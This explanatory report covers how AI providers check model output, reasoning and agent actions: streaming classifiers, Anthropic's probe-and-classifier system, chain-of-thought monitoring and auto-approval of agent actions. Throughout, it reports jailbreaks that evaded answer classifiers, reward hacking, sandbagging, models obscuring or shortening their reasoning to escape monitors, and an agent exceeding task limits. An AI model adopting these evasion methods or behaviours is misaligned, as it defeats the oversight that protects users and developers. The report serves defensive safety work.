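With f = 0.1%, 16 checks would block about 1.6% of harmless answers. Checking each of 160 tokens at the same error rate would block 14.8%. To keep the total at 0.1% over 16 sentences, each check could be wrong only about once in 16,000 times.

Each check rereads much of the same text, so real errors are correlated. If a safe answer about the history of poisoning looks suspicious after three sentences, it will probably look suspicious after four. If the errors coincided perfectly, 16 checks would wrongly flag no more safe answers than one check, so for f = 0.1% the true share flagged is probably between 0.1% and 1.6%. SentGuard's 7.41% already includes the combined effect of repeated checks, because it counts a safe answer as flagged if any check flags it. Over 16 independent checks, it would correspond to an error rate of about 0.5% per check.

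The formula also shows why Qwen's rule of two unsafe tokens in a row is useful. If a checker wrongly flags 1% of harmless tokens and stops at the first alarm, it blocks 80% of harmless 160-token answers. Requiring two consecutive alarms reduces this to about 1.6%, again assuming independent errors. The real improvement is smaller because checkers tend to make the same mistake on neighbouring tokens.

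The Streaming Content Monitor's fixed count works less well for long answers. At the same 1% error rate, a harmless answer of 1,000 tokens triggers ten false alarms on average, enough to stop it even with k set to 10. A provider that expects answers of very different lengths would do better to count only the alarms within a recent window.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, describes a system that combines smoothing over several tokens with a second check. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The previous system had one classifier for the user's question and another that read only the answer. Attackers got around the answer classifier by telling the model to use harmless names for chemicals, such as "food flavorings". Anthropic therefore built an exchange classifier, which reads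 the answer together with the question. This stopped more attacks but required 50% more computation than the old pair, so the team looked for a way to do the same job with less computation.

The cheapest part is a linear probe, a small formula applied to the activations of the model that is writing the answer:

p(harmful | text so far) = σ(W·ψ + b)

Here ψ is the list of activations at the current token, taken from every layer of the model. Training sets the weights W and the constant b, and the function σ converts the score into a probability of harm. A score of zero means a probability of 50%, and a negative score means harm is unlikely. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, such a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate checker with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

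The team then smooths the score by averaging it over 16 tokens. Suppose the name of a poison scores 5 and the 15 tokens before it score −2 each. The average is about −1.6, which corresponds to a 17% probability of harm, so one alarming word is not enough to stop a history essay. A passage of instructions would raise the average by keeping the score high for many tokens. In live use, the system replaces the 16-token average with a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number.

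### The weighted loss

Smoothing does not solve the problem of the shared opening. For that, Anthropic changed the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Ordinary training counts the error at every token equally. Anthropic instead gives token t the weight

w_t = exp(z_t/τ) / Σ exp(z/τ)

where z_t is the smoothed score at that token, the sum runs over all the scored tokens in the exchange, and τ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. Anthropic set τ to 1.

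For example, suppose an exchange has only four scored positions, and the probe gives them scores of −4, −4, −4 and 3. These scores classify the first three positions as harmless and the last as harmful.

| Label of the whole exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with Anthropic's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 3.03 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 0.78 | 3.04 |

If the exchange is harmful, the probe has worked as its designers want by raising the alarm only once the harmful part appears. Equal weights would still penalize it heavily for scoring the opening as harmless. Anthropic's weights almost ignore the opening, so the loss is close to zero. If the exchange is harmless, the alarm at the end is a mistake, and Anthropic's weights penalize it about four times as much as equal weights would. This heavier penalty suits streaming because a single false alarm cuts off everything that follows, even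 if the probe scored the rest correctly.

In Anthropic's tests on about 7,000 jailbreak exchanges, smoothing and weighting each reduced successful attacks, and using both worked best. With all layers included, the probe alone let through about 1.4%. An attack counted as stopped if the alarm came at any point while the model was writing, which is the right measure only if the service holds the whole answer.

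### The second classifier and the results

In the full system, the probe monitors every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, reads the exchange as well. The system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives a score of 2 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is −0.25, a probability of about 44%. The probe's score thus gets a little more than half the weight, even after the probe refers a case to the classifier. Anthropic combines the two because they make different mistakes. On jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores agreed less with an external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores agreed with each other, and the probe paired with an external classifier outperformed two external classifiers.

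Anthropic ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026 as a shadow deployment, scoring real traffic without blocking anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic. The second classifier therefore cleared about 99% of the exchanges the probe flagged, and a probe that blocked all of them itself would have been unusable.

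The paper compares four generations of the system. It reports each generation's compute use relative to the oldest, and defines a serious breach as an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about weapons.

| System | Computing cost | Refused on real traffic | Serious breaches | Attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate question and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
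| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two external classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The final system's clearest gain is in computation. It needs about one-fortieth as much as the exchange classifier and one-eighth as much as the two external classifiers. The improvement in refusals is less impressive than the paper's headline suggests. Anthropic compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% it reported for its first system in 2025, but a later version of that first design had a rate of only 0.073%, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

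People paid to attack the final system spent about 1,736 hours on it, and none of them found a universal jailbreak, a method that got answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. This is encouraging, but the result rests on a single serious breach, which took 30 hours to find. If the final system were as weak as the oldest one, and attempts were independent, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 breaches on average, but would still produce one or none about 12% of the time. The evidence for reading questions and answers together is stronger. The three systems that do so had 8 breaches in nearly a million attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the system that did not.

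OpenAI also uses two tiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* cites OpenAI's 2025 safety reports, which describe a fast first classifier that only checks whether the content is about a sensitive topic, such as biology. A second classifier, which uses more compute, then examines the content that the first one flags. Anthropic's first-tier probe instead looks for attempts to get harmful content. Detecting a topic is easier, but a topic filter also sends harmless content, such as biology homework, to the second tier.

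### Probes in other systems

Google DeepMind uses probes on Gemini, its main family of models, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) covers users' prompts and leaves the model's outputs for later work. The system accepts the probe's verdict when the score is very high or very low and sends the remaining cases to a language model. With about 8% of cases going to the language model, the system made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone, although the margin of error was wide.

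The team also found that probes trained on short texts did badly on long ones. If a probe averages its scores over a 50-page document, a few harmful lines barely change the result. Taking the highest score instead avoids this. But Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the probe.

Probes can also overreact to keywords. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) shows several probes flagging a discussion of game strategy as if the player meant real harm.

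Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, address the shared opening with better labels. They built a probe for a Reflection AI model. A language model divided each training conversation into separate requests, explanations and actions, then labelled each one, so a refusal in the middle of an attack counts as harmless. When the labelling model was unsure, the team left the piece unlabelled. The probe also has a small memory that carries information from earlier tokens, and the team trained it with a version of Anthropic's weighted loss.

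With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a calibration set, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful pieces, compared with 72.7% for a large language model reading the text. The probe's training labels came from the same procedure as the test labels, which probably gave it an advantage. In a replay of earlier attacks, the probe reduced their estimated success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. Alfano and colleagues counted an attack as blocked if the alarm came by the end of the response, so this figure, too, applies only if the service holds the text until then.

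### Why 7.41% and 0.05% are not comparable

SentGuard wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe answers. Anthropic's system would have refused 0.05% of all exchanges in real traffic, including any that deserved refusal. Because the two rates measure different things, they don't show that Anthropic's checker is 150 times more careful.

The texts differ even more. Safety benchmarks contain many answers about violence, drugs and crime, because easy examples would not reveal much about a checker. Most real users want help with an email or some code. Suppose that sensitive but harmless answers make up 0.5% of a chatbot's traffic, and that a checker wrongly flags 7.41% of them and nothing else. The same checker could then flag 7.41% of a benchmark made up of such answers but only 0.037% of all the chatbot's traffic.

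The two systems also differ in scope, since SentGuard covers eight categories of harm while Anthropic's classifiers cover only weapons capable of mass casualties, which few people ask about. Each provider also chooses its own threshold, so a low refusal rate may reflect a lenient threshold. A fair comparison would run both checkers on the same texts, under the same definition of harm, with thresholds set to catch the same share of harmful answers.

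A low average refusal rate can also hide a high rate for a few users. If 1% of exchanges concerned advanced biology or chemistry and all of Anthropic's refusals occurred in them, 5% of those exchanges would be refused. Anthropic found that its probe, used alone, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than its external classifiers did.

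## Checking the model's reasoning before the answer

The reasoning a model writes before its answer is often several times longer than the answer, and providers have two reasons to check it. It may contain something harmful that users shouldn't see, like the lethal dose in the poisoning example. It may also show that a harmful or deceptive answer or action is coming. Providers mostly handle the first problem by not showing anyone the raw reasoning. Catching a harmful or deceptive answer or action in advance is harder, because it depends on how much the reasoning reveals.

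### What providers do with raw reasoning

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all hide their hosted models' raw reasoning from customers. By default, developers using recent models get only the answer. According to OpenAI's current documentation, developers can ask for a summary, although they may first have to verify their organisation. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar option. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that a different model summarises Claude's reasoning and that no setting returns the original. A summary needs its own check because it is new text and could still reveal the dose in the hidden reasoning.

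AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* records that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models return summaries. When Anthropic withheld part of Claude 3.7's reasoning for safety, the developer received that part in encrypted form. AWS's *Thinking encryption* suggested telling users that this "doesn't affect the quality of responses", which is true because the model keeps the withheld text. The developer sends the encrypted block back with the next message, and the server decrypts it so that Claude can continue from there. Anthropic's service can still return such blocks. Encryption hides the withheld reasoning from the reader, but the model can still use it, so stopping the answer takes a separate check.

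A user might try to get around this by asking the model to repeat its reasoning in the answer. Several Claude models may refuse such a request, and the refusal has its own label, `reasoning_extraction`.

OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives safety as the reason for showing only summaries of the model's reasoning. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, add the commercial reason that competitors could train their own models on the raw text. That reason would hold even if every chain of thought were harmless, so better checkers alone probably won't persuade companies to show raw reasoning again.

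With an open model, the developer has to hold back the raw reasoning, because anyone who runs the model can read everything it writes. gpt-oss is one such model, released for others to download, and OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers not to show the raw reasoning to end users, though it may help researchers who study how models work.

### What hidden reasoning costs users and researchers

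Customers pay for reasoning they cannot read. In a sample response in OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, 86% of the output tokens (1,024 of 1,186) are reasoning. Anthropic and Google also charge for the full reasoning even when the customer sees only a summary. If the answer is wrong, that summary is the customer's only clue to where the reasoning went wrong. Developers who use these models also can't run a checker on the raw reasoning, so only the provider can do that check.

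Outside researchers lose more when developers hide a model's reasoning. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, could read Astra's reasoning for two days of a three-day evaluation. It could not read GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5. Davies and Bearman point out that outsiders cannot reproduce a company's measurements of its models' reasoning without the reasoning itself. They recommend giving access to vetted outsiders, such as independent evaluators, governments and accredited researchers. Several developers shared raw chains of thought with METR, a non-profit evaluator, in a pilot assessment in early 2026. The recommendation seems a reasonable compromise, because neither the safety reason nor the commercial reason for hiding the text requires hiding it from an evaluator bound by a contract.

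### Checking while the user waits

The checker can work while the model writes its hidden reasoning, when the user is already waiting. OpenAI's sample response has 1,024 tokens of reasoning and 162 tokens of answer. If the model writes 80 tokens per second, the reasoning takes 12.8 seconds and the answer takes about 2 more.

Suppose a slow, thorough checker reads the reasoning in four chunks of 256 tokens and takes one second per chunk. The model takes 3.2 seconds to write a chunk, so the first three verdicts arrive before the reasoning is finished. The last arrives at 13.8 seconds, when the model has written about half the answer into the buffer. If the service holds the whole answer anyway, the user gets it at about 14.8 seconds and the reasoning check adds no delay. If the service releases the answer sentence by sentence, a first sentence of ten tokens is ready at about 13 seconds, and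 the reasoning check delays it by about 0.8 seconds.

The same checker would be too slow for the answer itself. Checking the answer in ten-token sentences, at one second each, would add about 14 seconds. A large model is therefore much more practical as a checker of the reasoning than of the answer. Some checkers of ordinary text can also check reasoning, and Yu and colleagues trained SentGuard on both reasoning and answers.

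When the model reasons less, there is less time to run the check before the answer starts. With 100 tokens of reasoning, the model starts its answer after 1.25 seconds, and almost all of a one-second check would run after that point. This matters for Astra, which writes shorter chains of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and more often writes almost no reasoning.

### How much reading the reasoning adds

This second use of reasoning is called chain-of-thought monitoring. In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI gave an early demonstration in a study of reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training without doing the task properly. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) describes the experiment. The researchers reward the model for passing one set of tests and hold back a second set. At first the model improves on both. Later its score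 on the first set keeps rising while its score on the second collapses, and its reasoning openly describes the tricks it is using. Another language model can detect the cheating by reading that reasoning.

In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues argued more broadly for checking models' reasoning in a position paper whose title called the method "a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety". A few months later, *Can Reasoning Models Obfuscate Reasoning?* (2025) reported one of the largest measured benefits. In its tests, models worked on a task while also pursuing a harmful side task. Checkers that read only the reasoning detected about 96% to 98% of cases, compared with 8% to 20% for checkers that saw only the actions. The models had not been told to conceal anything, so these results are close to the best case. When the researchers told models to conceal their reasoning, the advantage remained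 in one model and disappeared in another.

OpenAI's tests of Astra, published in September 2026, are more recent and cover more kinds of behaviour. They use a set of evaluations by Guan and colleagues (2025). Astra performs a task, and GPT-5.6 Sol then acts as the checker and answers a question about what Astra did. The question might be whether a planted hint changed Astra's answer, which theorems it used in a proof, or whether it cheated on a coding problem. The checker sees only the reasoning, only the actions and outputs, or everything. The score combines two rates:

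g-mean² = share of real cases caught × share of innocent cases cleared

A checker that catches 80% of the real cases and clears 90% of the innocent ones scores 0.72. A checker that flags everything scores zero because it clears none of the innocent cases.

OpenAI found that checkers that saw the reasoning still did substantially better than those that saw only actions, and that longer reasoning generally made checking easier. But seeing the reasoning helped less with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol. Checkers scored lower on Astra's reasoning than on Sol's at most lengths, but higher on Astra's actions alone. Astra's short or empty chains of thought accounted for most of the drop in reasoning-based scores, and the gap between the models narrowed when OpenAI compared longer chains.

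In one test based on health questions, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a medical justification that appeared independent of that opinion. On impossible coding tasks, Astra tended to describe its workaround as ordinary tidying of the code, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol more openly described bypassing the rule. Astra's higher score for actions is not entirely good news, because in one test of leaking confidential figures, it scored better because it hid them in conspicuous places, where the checker found them more easily.

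How useful the reasoning is for release decisions depends on the kind of harm. OpenAI's results suggest that a checker can recognise many highly destructive actions without reading the reasoning. Deleting a company's database, for example, looks bad whatever the model wrote beforehand. Reasoning matters more for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test or a piece of research), because a deliberate failure can look exactly like an honest one.

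For example, in a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Astra worked on difficult cybersecurity challenges and often asked the user for permission to go further. In some runs it went ahead after receiving only automated replies, and in some of those it recognised in its raw reasoning that the replies were automated. Its actions alone wouldn't show whether it had mistaken an automated reply for consent. But the institute also found that, in a subset of runs where violations were likely, Astra considered the limits of its task every time and often went beyond them anyway. A checker therefore can't assume that a model will follow the rules just because it mentions them in its reasoning.

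These scores don't transfer directly to a check before release. The checker that is given everything has the results of the model's tool calls, which don't exist until the action has happened. The reasoning-only scores are a better guide for a single answer, because the reasoning is complete before the answer begins. But when an agent works in many steps, a checker given the finished record has later reasoning that a checker at the first step wouldn't.

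There is less evidence from real incidents. Davies and Bearman report that after OpenAI's agents took unsanctioned actions in the Hugging Face incident, the company said its reasoning monitor, which was not running, would probably have caught the activity. That is plausible, but it is the company's own judgement of what would have happened.

### What the reasoning can leave out

The main objection to this kind of check is that the written reasoning may not contain what led to the answer. Davies and Bearman describe three ways this can happen. The model may settle on an answer first and then write a justification for it. It may need the extra computation that comes with writing more tokens, while the words reveal little about that computation. Or it may encode information in its choice of words, which researchers call steganography.

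Each calls for a different test. Researchers can plant a hint and see whether the reasoning mentions its influence, as in the health questions. They can delete or corrupt part of the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. They can look for a hidden code by paraphrasing the reasoning and seeing whether performance drops. OpenAI has found no sign that Astra can use steganography, and concludes that the danger may be largely limited to tasks the model can do without written reasoning.

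That limit is less reassuring than it was, because Astra can do far more without written reasoning than earlier models could. The UK AI Security Institute's tests suggest that the length of the tasks it can do this way may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI does not let customers switch off Astra's reasoning, but the model can still write very little reasoning before it answers.

Astra is also much better at following instructions about how to reason. OpenAI measured this by pairing exam questions with instructions such as avoiding certain words or writing only in lowercase. For chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one example, Astra was told to think about anything except the question. It wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk and then gave the right answer.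 The question asked for a fact the model could recall without working anything out, which fits OpenAI's view that the model can hide its thinking only on easier tasks.

This ability is a warning sign, but it doesn't show how well a checker will perform. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared 12 models and found that the relationship between obeying such instructions and being easy to monitor depended on the instruction and the test. The trend also varies between companies. Davies and Bearman report a slight increase in this kind of control for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, and no increase for Google's Gemini 4 Argon after Google adjusted for the length of the reasoning.

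A model's design could also affect how useful its reasoning is to a checker. A looped model passes its internal state through the same layers several times before it writes each token, so it can do more work without writing it down. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested two small looped models. On a law task, the score for a checker that saw only the smaller model's actions fell from 93 to 32 as the number of loops rose from four to eight. Scores based on the reasoning were higher overall and stayed fairly stable on most tasks. At this size, looping did not make the reasoning useless to a checker, and if anything the reasoning became more valuable as the actions became harder to interpret. Press reports said that Astra has a looped design, which OpenAI has not confirmed. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture does not explain Astra's greater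 control over its reasoning.

Even honest reasoning can be hard to read. When OpenAI published reasoning from agents that had misbehaved, it added "plain-language interpretations" next to the original text. A human reviewer with seconds to approve an action would struggle without these interpretations, but they could introduce mistakes.

### Training against the checker

Developers could make the problem worse by punishing a model in training whenever its reasoning looks bad. Baker and colleagues added the checker's verdict to the reward. At first the checker caught the cheating and the model lost reward for it, but later the cheating continued and the checker stopped detecting it. A model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by not writing about it. Hiding the cheating can score higher because the model still gets the reward for passing the tests, and training favours whatever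 scores highest.

Supporters of release checks can reasonably reply that if the checker only blocks outputs, and its verdicts never enter the reward, a block does not change the model. The model keeps the same tendency to write down what it is doing. This is a strong reason to keep a release checker separate from training, even though its flagged examples would make convenient training data.

It removes only part of the pressure. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning in training, yet the reasoning became less informative, and Astra gained more control over it during reinforcement learning, the training stage that uses rewards. The company is still investigating why. One possible explanation is that training on answers alone also shapes the reasoning behind them. According to *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*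 (2026), Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026) showed that supervising only the output can make a model obscure its reasoning, and that the effect spreads to other tasks.

A badly designed reward can do similar damage. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), models trained on flawed rewards cheated at least 59% of the time on coding and at least 93% on the other tasks. The checker missed most of it. Some models wrote reasoning that appeared to follow the rules and then cheated in the output, while others almost stopped reasoning. Replacing a weak checker with a much stronger one raised average scores on two versions of the g-mean² measure by only 0.09 and 0.12. The checker worked when a model's reasoning stayed long and included a draft of the final output, but in that case checking the output might have worked too.

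Verdicts can also influence training indirectly, even when they are kept out of the reward formula. OpenAI uses its monitoring to find ways to improve its models' alignment, which is sensible, but developers who keep adjusting a model until the alerts stop may select one that merely writes fewer incriminating things. They would need other evidence that the behaviour had improved, such as tests that did not involve the checker.

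Some of the pressure arises without training. In one of OpenAI's tests, telling Astra that a checker was reading its reasoning could make it write much less, and it sometimes escaped detection as a result. Retries can have a similar effect, because a service that asks for a new answer after every block keeps generating answers until one passes. Suppose every attempt is harmful and the checker has an independent 90% chance of catching each one. With four attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. A service that blocks answers because of suspicious reasoning should therefore limit retries or send the case to a person.

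*Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, predicts that within a year, reading a model's reasoning will very likely stop being adequate for how developers now use it. The forecast is based largely on one model. OpenAI itself expects to lose much of its confidence in detecting many kinds of misbehaviour if later models become harder to monitor in the same way, and it is looking at alternatives such as probes that read activations. The reasoning still adds useful evidence, and checking it delays the user only slightly. But a provider should not release an answer or action merely because the reasoning shows no sign of misbehaviour.

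## Checking an agent's actions before they are carried out

Even when the reasoning looks harmless, a service can check the action itself. An action is easier to hold than an answer, because it takes effect only when a separate program carries it out. For a long time that program asked the user for permission. In 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI began handing most of these decisions to a second model, partly because users were approving nearly everything.

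### One deletion, from request to execution

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to free up space on a laptop. The agent finds a 40-gigabyte folder called "old_results" and decides to delete it. The agent's language model can only write text, so it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool (delete a folder) and its arguments (the folder's location). Normally a program on the laptop reads the call and deletes the folder. To hold the action, the program stores the call and makes the agent wait.

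The program then gathers evidence for the checker. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, lists what a check on a high-impact action can cover: whether the agent may use the tool, whether the user wanted the action, whether the arguments are well formed, whether sensitive values came from a trusted source, and whether the action breaks a policy. The user may not have wanted the deletion, because they asked for space and never mentioned "old_results". An email might be doubtful if the agent took the recipient's address from a web page.

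In the simplest design, the checker returns "allow" or "block". *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a checker of this kind in which a block ends the whole task. The checker fails closed, so an unreadable verdict also counts as a block. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) adds a third verdict, which sends the agent a correction and lets it try again. If the agent runs out of retries, the system blocks the call and alerts a person.

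Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, also lets the agent continue after a block. It gives the agent the checker's reason for refusing and prompts it to find a safer way, such as moving the folder to the recycle bin. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user. If the checker approves the deletion, the program carries out the stored call and returns the result to the agent.

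Feedback has a measurable benefit over ending the task. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested feedback on agents facing harmful requests and prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or file to hijack an agent. Feedback cut harmful tool calls by 65% on average, and agents under prompt injection completed about 10% more of their legitimate tasks.

### Why an action is a natural place to stop

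An agent's action, such as deleting a folder, is discrete, so the software doesn't have to decide where to split it for checking. The action's exact form is also known, including the folder's location. Because the check happens before the action is carried out, blocking it leaves the folder unchanged.

A checker can't always tell an action's effect from its form. A call that runs a program named "cleanup" looks harmless, but the program may delete everything on the disk. Claude Code's checker is therefore instructed to judge a command by what it does. If the agent writes a program and then runs it, the checker evaluates the program's contents.

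Checkers built for text often miss dangerous actions because a harmful command may contain no offensive words. *AgentTrust* (2026) gives the example of a command that erases a whole disk. A text checker judges it by the surrounding words, not by whether it can be undone. Mou and colleagues measured this weakness on 1,220 proposed actions, some of which followed planted instructions. The version of Qwen3Guard that checks whole answers does well on conversations but caught only 1.7% of the unsafe actions.

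An agent usually needs the result of one action before it can choose the next, so most of the time spent checking actions adds to the length of the task. Holding text causes less delay because the model can write the next sentence while the checker reads the previous one.

### What the checker should receive

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a checker that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own messages or the results of its tools. Anthropic removes the agent's messages so that the agent can't talk the checker into approving an action, for example by writing that the user had implicitly agreed. It removes the tool results because they may contain planted instructions.

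In Anthropic's tests of the alternatives, adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the checker worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. Giving it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but the checker then blocked things the user had plainly asked for. Even with the chosen design, the checker in the laptop example can't determine whether the agent found "old_results" in the list of files or invented it, because the checker never receives that list.

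Giving the checker some facts about the agent's environment can help it judge an action. Claude Code now looks up whether a code repository is public before the agent sends anything to it, because an upload that is routine for a private repository can be a leak if the repository is public. It also checks for unsaved work before running a command that would discard it. When Apollo Research attacked the checker with synthetic examples, Anthropic responded mainly by supplying more such context, and the miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

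### Fixed rules

A fixed rule compares the call with a list, takes almost no time and always gives the same result for the same call. Claude Code uses one to let the agent read and search files without further checks. It also allows edits inside the user's project, because the user can review and reverse them with version control, software that keeps earlier versions of files. OpenAI's Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that by default lets it change files only in a chosen folder and blocks its network access. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the agent must request approval to go beyond these limits.

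Rules work well for actions that are nearly always safe or nearly always forbidden. They work poorly when safety depends on what the user wanted, such as whether to delete a particular folder. Strict rules then interrupt the user constantly, while loose ones allow too many unwanted actions. Users tend to loosen them. By June 2026, 5% of the people using Claude Code from the command line had allowed every command, and another 43% had allowed anything run through a general programming language such as Python. Anthropic regards these two permissions as practically equivalent, since a Python program can do almost anything the user can. Claude Code now suspends these broad rules when its automated checker is on.

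### People who approve without reading

A person can judge intent better than is possible by checking against a list, but only if they read the request. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that people look harder at one large decision than at many small ones.

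In a controlled study, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding task and, partway through, swapped one permission request for a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated checker blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, and its rate did not fall as sessions got longer.

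Combining the testers with the checker would have helped little, because the testers stopped only 6 commands that the checker allowed. A system that required both to approve would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, which is 0.6 percentage points more than the checker alone.

Anthropic was making the case for its new default. The testers were also working in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, so real users may do better. But Anthropic's figures from real use show the same pattern. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated checker. Users chose their own mode, though, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

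### Automated review by a second model

Claude Code's checker works in two stages. A fast filter, instructed to block when in doubt, gives a one-word verdict on each action that the fixed rules don't settle. If it blocks, the same model reviews the action again and writes out its reasoning before deciding. In the first version Anthropic described, the model was Claude Sonnet 4.6.

OpenAI's system, Auto-review, uses a separate agent to judge only the actions that would leave the sandbox. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) argue that the agent doing the task should not also approve its own actions, because its job is to finish the task and it may treat an approval step as one more obstacle. In a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and Auto-review judged the other 720, each of which would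 have interrupted a user under manual approval. Auto-review denied 7 actions, after which the main agent found a safer alternative in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in the other 3.

Both companies tested their checkers on overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes further than the user authorised.

| Checker | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
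| Anthropic, fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% of overeager actions, 1.8% of data leaks |
| Anthropic, both stages | 0.4% | 17% of overeager actions, 5.7% of data leaks |
| OpenAI, Auto-review | 0.9% | 9.7% of overeager actions, 0.7% of prompt injections |

The second stage makes Claude Code usable, because the fast filter alone would block about one harmless action in twelve, but it also lets more dangerous actions through. Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number" because it comes from real mistakes by its agent, whereas the data leaks and all of OpenAI's dangerous examples were synthetic. There were only 52 real mistakes, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. OpenAI's 0.9% is the share of user-approved actions that Auto-review denied. If those users were approving actions without reading them, some of the denials were probably correct.

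In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. In one case, a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the checker took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. A checker could make the same mistake with the laptop deletion, because "free up some space" sounds like permission to delete almost anything.

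Results also depend heavily on which actions reach the checker. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test with 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks on companies' computer systems, in which 81% of the risky actions got through. Many of these were file edits, which the fixed rules allow without sending them to the checker. The test was harder than everyday use, but it shows that even an easily reversed edit can be dangerous if another program acts on the file before anyone notices.

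A test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs shows that the success of prompt injection attacks depends heavily on the underlying agent. In 720 attempts per model, no attack succeeded against the Claude models with the checker on. Only 0.09% succeeded on average without it, so there were few successful attacks for the checker to prevent. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review reduced the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%, or by about 69%. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

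### Guard models trained for single steps

Mou and colleagues trained a smaller checker, TS-Guard, to judge an action before it runs. It checks whether the user's request is harmful and whether the action follows from planted instructions, then rates the action. On the 1,220 actions that defeated Qwen3Guard, TS-Guard caught 89.5% of the unsafe ones. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, caught all of them, but its overall accuracy of 55.7% implies that it also flagged about 62% of the safe actions. By the same calculation, TS-Guard flagged about 7% of the safe actions. That rate would still be far too high for Claude Code's ordinary traffic, although the test contains a much higher share of suspicious-looking actions.

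Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) addressed this balance in *StepGuard* by training a checker on generated groups of tasks that are identical up to one risky step. In one version the agent takes the risky action, in another it declines, and in a third it recognises the risk and finishes the task safely. The checker can't succeed by flagging a particular tool or a suspicious beginning, because the safe and unsafe versions share both. During training, the team also gave extra weight to safe or unsafe examples, whichever the checker was judging less accurately.

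On two sets of simulated agent tasks, StepGuard reduced successful attacks by 77.3%, while the share of legitimate tasks completed fell by 2.8 percentage points. Comparison with older checkers shows why training on single steps matters. AgentDoG, a checker of the same size, correctly judged 74% of finished tasks but only 52.5% of individual steps, while StepGuard correctly judged 83% of finished tasks and 85% of individual steps.

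### Choosing which actions to hold

A service needs a rule for sorting actions before checking them. The most important properties are whether the user can undo the action, whether it reaches anyone or anything outside the user's system, and how much the user or others could lose. Anthropic combines similar considerations in its 0-to-10 scale of harm, where overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

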